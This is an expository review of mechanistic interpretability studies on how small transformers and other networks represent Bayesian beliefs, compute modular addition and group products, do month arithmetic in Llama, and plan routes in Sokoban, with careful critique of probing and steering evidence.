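In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on ten-symbol sequences from a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own symbol. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85.

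Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each symbol updates the belief by its own rule, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Applying the three rules repeatedly in every order produces copies within copies, so the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the last layer's 64 activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. These controls show that the regression did not create the fractal from unrelated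 activations, but they don't show how the network produces it.

### What good prediction already requires

Suppose that a transformer predicts Mess3 perfectly by some method that has nothing to do with Bayes' rule. Its activations would still contain the beliefs. With Shai and colleagues' settings, the probability p that the next symbol is a given state's own symbol depends on the belief b in that state:

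p = 0.114 + 0.659b

Anyone who knows p can therefore calculate b. The argument also covers nearly optimal predictors, since an error of 0.01 in p changes the calculated b by only about 0.015. The beliefs should be decodable whichever accurate method the network uses, so finding them gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between step-by-step Bayesian updating and any other accurate method.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove a more general result in *Computational Mechanics*. They group together all histories that give the same probabilities for the entire future, and show that these groups are the most compact representation that still allows the best possible prediction. A predictor that merged two groups would eventually make worse predictions than one that kept them separate.

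The linear fit shows slightly more than good performance requires. A transformer's output layer turns activations into log probabilities, but beliefs are a linear function of probabilities, not of their logarithms. A linear map from the log probabilities that gave the right belief at each corner of the triangle would turn an even split between two states into 0.57, 0.57 and −0.14 instead of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For the linear fit to be accurate, the activations must therefore contain somewhat more than the output does.

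A transformer can also predict the next symbol well without keeping distinctions that matter only for later symbols. Shai and colleagues' other process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so it matters only for predicting the third. A recurrent network would have to store the first bit in the single summary it carries forward, but a transformer can reread it when needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implications for transformers are much less obvious.

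The regression still recovered these distinctions. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the decoded ones, whereas distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31 per cent. This is better evidence than the fractal that the network represents beliefs and not just its next prediction. But no single layer contained the full geometry, so the regression had to combine all the layers. That gave it at least 256 activations to fit at most 2,046 distinct sequences, so an untrained network would be an important comparison.

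Such a comparison can change the conclusion. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93. An untrained transformer did about as well, and so did a regression on the last four symbols alone. The untrained result may not hold for Mess3, where the fit improved during training, but any record of recent symbols may be enough to recover a rough version of the beliefs.

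However, linear decodability isn't inevitable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation found in trained networks is therefore a result about training, but not yet about the steps of the computation. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates.

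### Adding corrections in parallel

Bayesian updating is sequential. If T(x) is the matrix of probabilities for moving between states while emitting symbol x, and π is the belief before any symbols, the belief after d symbols is

belief = πT(x₁)T(x₂)…T(x_d) / total

where the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attention layer instead adds up contributions from all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best update of that form would be. Their answer is

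r = π + Σ (bₛTⁿ − π)

Here bₛ is the belief after seeing only symbol s, n is the number of steps since s appeared, and T is the matrix of probabilities for moving between states, regardless of which symbol is emitted. Each symbol contributes a correction that fades with time and does not depend on the other symbols.

In the two-state example, a symbol's correction is 0.3 towards its own state, and it shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step. The table compares the two methods for sequences of three symbols. (The other four sequences are mirror images.)

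| Symbols, oldest first | Belief in A, step by step | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| b, a, a | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| a, b, a | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a, a, b | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The sum for three a's is above 1, so it can't be a probability. But both methods rank the sequences in the same order, so a later calculation could convert the sums into the correct beliefs without using the earlier symbols again.

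Piotrowski and colleagues found something very like this in one-layer transformers trained on different versions of Mess3. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the theory predicts that the attention paid to a symbol is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, which is 0.55 when x is 0.15. The trained attention weights followed this curve closely and hardly depended on which symbols had appeared. The vector that the attention head added for each symbol pointed towards one corner of a triangle, as the formula requires.

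Just after attention, the activations formed the fractal that the constrained formula predicts, which differs from the fractal of Bayesian beliefs. The layer's second half, a small network that works on each position separately, then warped this shape into the belief geometry. A researcher who looked only at the final activations would see that they matched Bayesian beliefs, but not that the network had reached that match in a different way.

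The theory also predicts when a single attention head will fail. If x is above 1/3, the process rarely stays in the same state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't supply corrections that alternate in sign. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head transformers predicted such processes worse and formed an incomplete version of the geometry. With a second head, the network learned the alternating pattern, with the two heads pushing in opposite directions. The exact Bayesian formula alone gives no reason to expect a second head to help in just these cases.

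This is much stronger evidence about the algorithm than the final fractal, but the account isn't complete. The formula fits best when each state emits its own symbol between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in Shai and colleagues' process. For the first two positions in a sequence, the symbols' initial activations point opposite to the predicted direction. The researchers can't yet explain this or fully describe the warping step. The main analysis covers one layer, though in the published version Piotrowski and colleagues report that later layers of deeper networks refine the constrained updates.

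Dai, Gao and colleagues' *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a related solution in another one-layer transformer. Its attention focused on a few recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of a predictor that adds a separate contribution from each of the last eight symbols. That predictor adds its contributions to log probabilities, whereas Piotrowski and colleagues' formula adds them to beliefs. Neither method updates a belief one symbol at a time.

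Accurate outputs on longer sequences wouldn't rule out such methods. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer whose uncertainty about a hidden Markov process matched the exact Bayesian value to within 0.0001 bits. Its uncertainty stayed close to that value on sequences up to 2.5 times as long as those in training. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm. The result is good evidence against memorisation, but a sum of fading corrections could also work on longer sequences, since the oldest symbols contribute almost nothing.

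If a network only approximates Bayesian inference, more training won't necessarily keep bringing it closer. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the fit to the beliefs kept improving along with the predictions. He trained another for 100 times as long, and its fit eventually got worse, then began to level off. This could happen if the network were converging to a nearby solution that a finite transformer can express. With only one run of this length, we don't know whether the result is typical.

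### Steering the beliefs

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the output of the network that Shai and colleagues had trained depends on the decoded beliefs. They used an ordinary linear regression to find the plane of activity that seemed to carry the beliefs, then steered the activity within that plane towards a chosen belief. The regression decoded beliefs almost perfectly, but the steering barely changed the network's predictions.

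This happens because of how regression sets its weights. For uncorrelated directions of activity, each weight is the direction's covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 5 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. The regression therefore relies on directions with very low variance, and a tiny change in activity along them alters its prediction without affecting the network's output. Ridge regression adds a constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, the low-variance direction's weight falls to about 0.1 and the other weight hardly changes.

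Steering along the plane found by ridge regression moved the predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The error was 0.214 for ordinary regression, the method Shai and colleagues had used. So the network does use activity that carries the beliefs, but ordinary regression finds the wrong directions.

However, Emneby and colleagues intervened at the final normalisation step, after which only the output layer remains. Their result shows that the output depends on this activity, but not that the network uses it to form later beliefs. Because beliefs and next-symbol probabilities carry the same information in Mess3, changing one also changes the other.

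### Language models that read a new process

Pretrained language models can learn to predict a hidden Markov process from a long prompt. Dai and colleagues compared possible algorithms inside Qwen-3-1.7B by replacing its activity at one position with activity from a different history. When hidden states changed slowly and symbols were noisy, beliefs about the hidden state were already decodable in the first three layers, but replacing even the whole activation there didn't move the prediction towards the one for the other history. Later layers could still use the original symbols at every other position. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, the beliefs were decodable and the replacements failed at every layer tested.

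The most effective replacements in Qwen used the output of a predictor based on only the last few symbols. Dai and colleagues concluded that language models use approximations of this kind rather than optimal step-by-step inference. The comparison somewhat favours that conclusion, because the short-window quantity they inserted was a prediction of the next symbol, which is closer to the model's output than a belief about hidden states is.

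In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 processes. For each combination of model and process, the best linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the beliefs could be recovered more accurately from the activations than from the true next-symbol probabilities, so the activations contained some of the information that matters only for predicting later symbols. However, on four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only about as accurately as a method that uses just the last 4 to 11 symbols, which is compatible with Dai and colleagues' conclusion.

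Balcells and colleagues also inserted new beliefs at the last ten positions. In later layers, this moved the models' predictions towards those the new beliefs implied, while inserting random beliefs did not. But inserting a belief also inserts its next-symbol prediction, which could account for the whole effect. They therefore changed only the part of the belief that does not affect the next-symbol prediction. They could detect this change in later layers, but whether it affects predictions of later symbols is unresolved.

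The three-bit process would allow a clean test of whether the network carries its beliefs forward or works out each prediction afresh from the symbols. After the first bit, researchers could change the network's belief about that bit from 0 to 1 while leaving the symbol in the prompt unchanged. The next prediction should stay at 50:50 either way. Once the network has read the second bit, its prediction of the third should flip if it carries its beliefs forward and stay the same if it doesn't.

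## Two algorithms for modular addition that share the same features

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Researchers have trained small networks to do this, often with 59 or 113 as the divisor, and found two algorithms that use the same features and can both get every sum right.

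### The clock algorithm

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and learns an embedding, a list of values that represents the number inside the network. After training, the embeddings often place the numbers on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the number t is at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w is 2πk divided by the number of hours. A frequency of 1 gives an ordinary clock face. With a frequency of 5 on a 12-hour clock, each number is five hours past the previous one.

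The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On each circle, it multiplies the coordinates of a and b and combines the products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c by comparing this point with c's own position:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the two points are (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1). The products give (0.87, 0.50), which is the position of 1.

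On a 113-hour clock with a frequency of 1, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. Adding up the scores from several circles widens the gap, because neighbours on one circle are far apart on others. With frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

Those are the five main frequencies of a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The weights that turned the activity of its last neurons into scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along the matching directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity.

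Ablations showed that the network used these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, which falls as the network gives right answers more probability. Removing everything else from the scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

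The training curves gave similar evidence. The network saw 30 per cent of all possible sums and soon memorised them, but it did badly on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the training data. Then it suddenly improved, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores of earlier versions of the network. From about 1,400 passes onwards, this hurt performance on the training sums more and more, although the network was not yet any better at new ones. It was already building the general solution, and the sudden improvement came as training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and apply them to earlier versions, and Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when grokking would happen.

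This evidence shows that the network uses the five frequencies and when it began using them. It shows less clearly what the network calculates with them.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described another algorithm that starts from the same circles. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

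The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. For 10 + 3, the answer is 1 and the midpoint lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of 1. For 6 + 7, the answer is also 1, but the midpoint lies at 195 degrees, directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

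To do this, it needs to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily compute absolute values, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, for which it can use attention. The pizza algorithm's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

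which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 1 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So are the midpoints of 8 and 2 and of 9 and 3, although the answers are 8, 10 and 12. A circle with this frequency therefore carries no answer for such pairs, and the network has to rely on its other circles.

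For the right answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, which leaves only the distance. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to sums with the same answer:

| Sum | a − b | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 + 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Across all inputs and answers, though, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 2√2/π, or about 0.90. The clock formula would therefore explain 81 per cent of the variation in the scores of a perfect pizza network, and a researcher who knew of no other algorithm might well accept that as a good fit. Ablating frequencies wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both algorithms depend on them. Nanda and colleagues' results favour the clock for their network, because the clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in its scores.

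### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. To test whether the correct answer's score depended on a − b, they divided how much the score varied among pairs with the same difference by how much it varied among all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if the difference determines the score and near 1 if it is irrelevant. It was 0.17 in a network with fixed attention and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention.

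"The Clock and the Pizza" also measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect the scores in the same way. They should in the pizza algorithm, which averages the embeddings, but generally not in the clock algorithm, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The similarity was 99 per cent with fixed attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention. The 99 per cent figure is good evidence against the clock algorithm but weak evidence for the pizza algorithm. Fixed attention mostly passes on the sum of the two embeddings, and almost any algorithm that used only the sum would give the same result.

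The best evidence for the pizza algorithm comes from isolating one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With only one circle, this network got 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain values of a − b, whereas the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention didn't depend on a − b.

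The network with fixed attention also had three extra circles, arranged so that numbers opposite each other on a main circle were close together on an extra one. Removing these extra circles only lowered accuracy from 100 to 99.7 per cent, even though they seem well suited to correcting the pizza algorithm's weakness. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they helped early in training and became redundant later, so they were decodable in the finished network but hardly used.

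The researchers mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock instead of the pizza, and the transition was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock, and one very wide network learned the pizza even with ordinary attention alone. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, so most of them used some other method.

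### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They examined the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency in one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks. These inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the circle that adding angles would produce. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of their variation. Networks with fixed attention were also nearly indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention by this kind of measure, across 703 trained networks of each design. Zhong and colleagues' own measures didn't always separate the two designs either.

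The researchers concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm. They proved that the disc must appear if each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b that have the same phase, meaning that both waves peak at the same number. If the phases are independent, the network keeps the two positions separate, as happened in a design that received the embeddings side by side.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network share a first step, but it does not explain their outputs. If the clock network worked only from midpoints, its scores should be low for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and Zhong and colleagues found little sign of that. The remaining 1 per cent of the variation may matter more than its size suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in a + b, which the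 clock algorithm requires. Researchers could settle this by deleting everything outside the disc and checking whether the scores for opposite pairs fall.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a broader description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets. In their account, each neuron responds to an approximate coset, a group of numbers that lie close together on the neuron's circle, and the network finds the answer where many of these groups overlap.

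The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and it did in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used about half as many frequencies as there are hours. The researchers don't know why. On a 66-hour clock, networks also tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. But the description covers both algorithms partly because it is less specific than either. It leaves out whether a network multiplies or averages its inputs, so it can't predict whether the scores will depend on a − b.

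### Networks that multiply group elements

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs according to certain rules. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock algorithm to all finite groups using representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. The sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries is highest when c is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

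In a network trained on the 120 reorderings, the sums for two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. Keeping only those two components reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. They argued that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a coset, such as the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place. If the answer is in the coset, the neuron's two inputs cancel. If not, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of all the reorderings outside the coset. Combining many such tests leaves only one answer.

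Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both research teams had described real properties of the same neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how the neurons multiply matrices, and many sets of weights would fit the coset account, including some that give wrong answers.

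Wu and colleagues found that each representation in the network permutes a small set of vectors, and that the network needs a neuron for every pair of these vectors. This implies that each neuron depends on a single representation and also responds to cosets. The finding also explains why networks learn one representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The more common one needs 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

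To compare the explanations, the researchers use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings, but a good explanation should allow a quicker one. The researchers build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculate how far its scores for right answers exceed its scores for wrong ones, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is smaller than the lead, the real network must be right too.

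They tried this on 100 networks. The coset explanation did not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any of them. Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nearly 100 per cent for about half and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, many of which did not have the structure it describes.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it holds for the actual weights and every input, but a guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against one. Wu and colleagues had to turn the coset account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results were in the same direction as before. Those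 interventions therefore did little to support the coset account.

### Months and ordinary addition in Llama

Large language models represent months and weekdays in circles too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 into February. It does this rather than moving halfway round a 12-month circle, as the circular representation might suggest.

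They first looked for parts of the activity that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They swapped these parts between prompts and measured interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the output matched the algorithm's prediction. Swapping the starting month worked almost perfectly just before the neurons of layer 18, but accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points just after them. Swapping the answer worked from that point on. Weekdays, hours and plain addition showed the same pattern. At the position where Llama gives its answer, probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months or weekdays until layers 22 to 25, well after Llama had combined the two numbers.

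The most revealing evidence came from swapping activity between tasks. When the researchers copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Activity copied from "six months after August" into a plain sum made Llama answer 14. If Llama were moving around a 12-month circle, totals of 3 and 15 would both end at March, but the swaps produced different numbers for them.

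The swaps into plain sums produced the predicted total more than 60 per cent of the time, including cases in which Llama gave 114 instead of 14. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its activity from that question into a sum can produce 30, the correct total. The researchers had found the relevant activity separately for each task, so they had not trained for success across tasks.

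Llama appears to store the total on circles of its own, with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in plain addition, then used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only when they made the signals ten times as strong as usual, so other activity probably also carries some of the total. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that help compute the total in all the tasks.

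These swaps show what Llama adds, but either the clock or the pizza algorithm could produce the total on each circle. "Three months after August" would be a useful test because 3 and 8 are opposite each other on a circle with a period of 10, so a network that averaged the two points would get no answer from that circle.

### When symbols have no fixed meaning

All these circles depend on each number or month having a fixed meaning that the network can build into its embedding. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on group problems in which the symbols change meaning from one prompt to the next. Each prompt lists facts such as "kb = i", and the model has to complete another. It learned to do this almost perfectly, even for groups it had not seen in training, but the researchers found no circles.

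Several methods can often solve the same prompt. If "dp = p" has appeared before, the model can copy it. If the prompt also contains "dc = c", the model can infer that d leaves other symbols unchanged and reach the same answer. Todd and colleagues therefore listed five possible methods and constructed prompts to test each one, removing facts that would allow simple copying when testing the others. With 50 facts in the prompt, the model's accuracy was:

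| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100% |
| Copy the fact with its two symbols reversed | 98% |
| Recognise a symbol that leaves others unchanged | 99% |
| Rule out answers already taken by related facts | 97% |
| Chain several facts together | 60% |

The model therefore seems to have learned the first four methods but only part of the fifth. On random prompts that ruled out both kinds of copying, the methods together could account for nearly all of the model's success. That doesn't show which method the model used on any particular prompt, so the researchers also intervened on its attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer.

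A single head did most of the copying. When the researchers transferred its activity from a prompt containing the needed fact to one without it, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copied reversed facts, even in groups where order matters and the reversed fact can give the wrong answer. When the researchers added a false version of a fact to the prompt, the head raised the scores of both the true and false answers.

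## Planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Good players therefore look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that learned the game by trial and error, and concluded that it also looks ahead.

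The network's design, called DRC, comes from a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board and updates them using the numbers at neighbouring squares. The layers run three times, called ticks, before each move. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the network has a memory. In training, it gained 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and lost 0.01 per move. After training, it solved 97.3 per cent of new four-box puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

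Researchers call such a network model-free because its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. It could still have learned to search, or learned a large collection of responses to typical positions.

### What would count as search

By Bush and colleagues' definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Each part of this definition suggests an intervention:

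| What search requires | Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate futures | Change part of a candidate inside the network, but not the board | The rest of the plan changes to fit |
| An evaluation of them | Change the quantity that ranks the candidates | The preference switches, even to a worse candidate |
| A choice that depends on the evaluation | Disable the comparison | The network no longer settles on one candidate |

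If the network chose every move by habit, the board alone would determine the move, and it would have no candidates to change.

### Extra thinking time

The first evidence of planning came from behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DRC network's success rate improved by 4.7 per cent when it received the opening position ten times before moving. This improvement would be expected if the network used the extra time to search. But a network acting from habit could also improve, because information spreads from square to square and may need several ticks to cross the board.

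Bush and colleagues therefore built puzzles in which one box is beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target scores a point but seals the corridor. The network solved at least half of the puzzles with 2-square corridors without extra time, but with 14-square corridors it needed to stand still for three moves first to reach that rate.

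The delay fits a search that works backwards from the end of the corridor. It also fits a simple rule against blocking any opening that leads to a box, since information about the far box would take longer to travel through a longer corridor.

### Reading future moves

Bush and colleagues then trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, or "never" if no box would. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent, the figure that pushes the boxes, would next enter the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers at that square in one layer.

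A probe's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the squares that have a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label. Probes on the second layer had an average F1 over the five labels of 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent. Probes that received only the visible contents of the square scored 0.25 and 0.23.

This baseline is weak because the contents of one square are little help in predicting where a box will go, whereas the network's activity there may include information from all over the board. When the probes received a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline score for boxes rose to 0.52, while the network's score rose only to 0.95. An untrained network would be a better comparison, because it also mixes information from different squares. Even with a better baseline, accurate prediction wouldn't be enough to show planning, because the moves of a player with fixed habits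 are also predictable.

The probes suggest that the network stores its forecast as a map of routes instead of a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also considered whether it stores its next action, the action after that, and so on. Probes for actions up to ten moves ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they used the network's activity for the whole board.

The probes' predictions also became more accurate over 15 extra ticks before the first move. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the plan improving, but the labels used to score the probes come from what the agent later does, so the scores measure how well the predictions match its behaviour, not how good the plan is. Any process that gradually settles on a decision would produce the same rise in accuracy.

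Individual puzzles are more revealing. In one, the decoded route first took a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box, and then changed to a longer one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. The network also formed routes from boxes to targets on boards with no agent. In a forecast of behaviour, every square of such a board should be marked "never", since nobody is there to push, so the network seems to construct routes and not just predict its own behaviour. However, the researchers selected these examples, and the routes later disappeared on some of the boards without an agent.

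### Steering the routes

The network might still not use this map of future moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short option. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations at the squares of the short route, and the probe's direction for the appropriate move to the activations at the first square of the long one.

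In the third layer, this intervention made the agent take the long path in 98.8 per cent of puzzles and push the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random directions of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively. The 27.8 per cent figure had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the five random sets, so the box experiment is more convincing.

The steering results rule out the possibility that the arrows are a forecast the network doesn't use. But the agent might follow the arrows one at a time, without comparing routes.

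A further experiment in the corridor puzzles makes that less likely. The network failed all 200 puzzles without extra time. The researchers added an arrow for the agent stepping into the mouth of the corridor and left the box's arrows unchanged. In the second layer, this was highly successful at making the network push the box out of the way and solve the puzzle. Adding the box's new direction to the same layer worked no better than adding a random direction. The agent's arrow can't have acted as a direct instruction to move the box, so changing one part of the plan must have changed another, as the first test in the table requires. A fixed rule for keeping planned paths clear could also produce this, but such a rule would operate on plans and not just on the board.

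### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a similar network, trained for 2 billion moves. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which holds one number per square. In many channels, that number has a simple meaning. For example, if a "box down" channel is active at a square, a box there will later move down. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which carry the plan for boxes, the agent, or both.

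The weights between these channels build routes in four steps:

1. The image of the board activates short segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each segment by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase the dead end, so that another branch can grow.
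4. Where two directions compete at a square, each weakens the other until one wins.

To test the third step, the researchers made the negative values beside a wall positive. In one puzzle, the network then drew a route through the wall. They made the same change in 512 puzzles, at moments when part of a route had just collapsed next to a negative value. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels that hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9 per cent in channels for nearer moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values also have other functions in the channels for nearer moves, such as settling the competition between directions.

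To test the fourth step, they used a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, one starting downwards and the other to the right. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both stayed active, as the third test in the table requires.

In the second test, Taufeeque and colleagues examined how the network ranks candidate routes. They took a puzzle with a route of 7 squares and another of 13, and wrote both into the network's starting activity, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. So rather than comparing lengths, the network favours the route that connects first or most strongly. The shorter route usually does, because all routes grow at about the same speed. For example, if routes grew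 by one square at each end per round, 7 squares would take four rounds and 13 would take seven.

This is the best evidence against habits, because the board was the same both times and only the state of the candidates inside the network differed. But it comes from a single puzzle, and the experiment would be worth repeating on hundreds.

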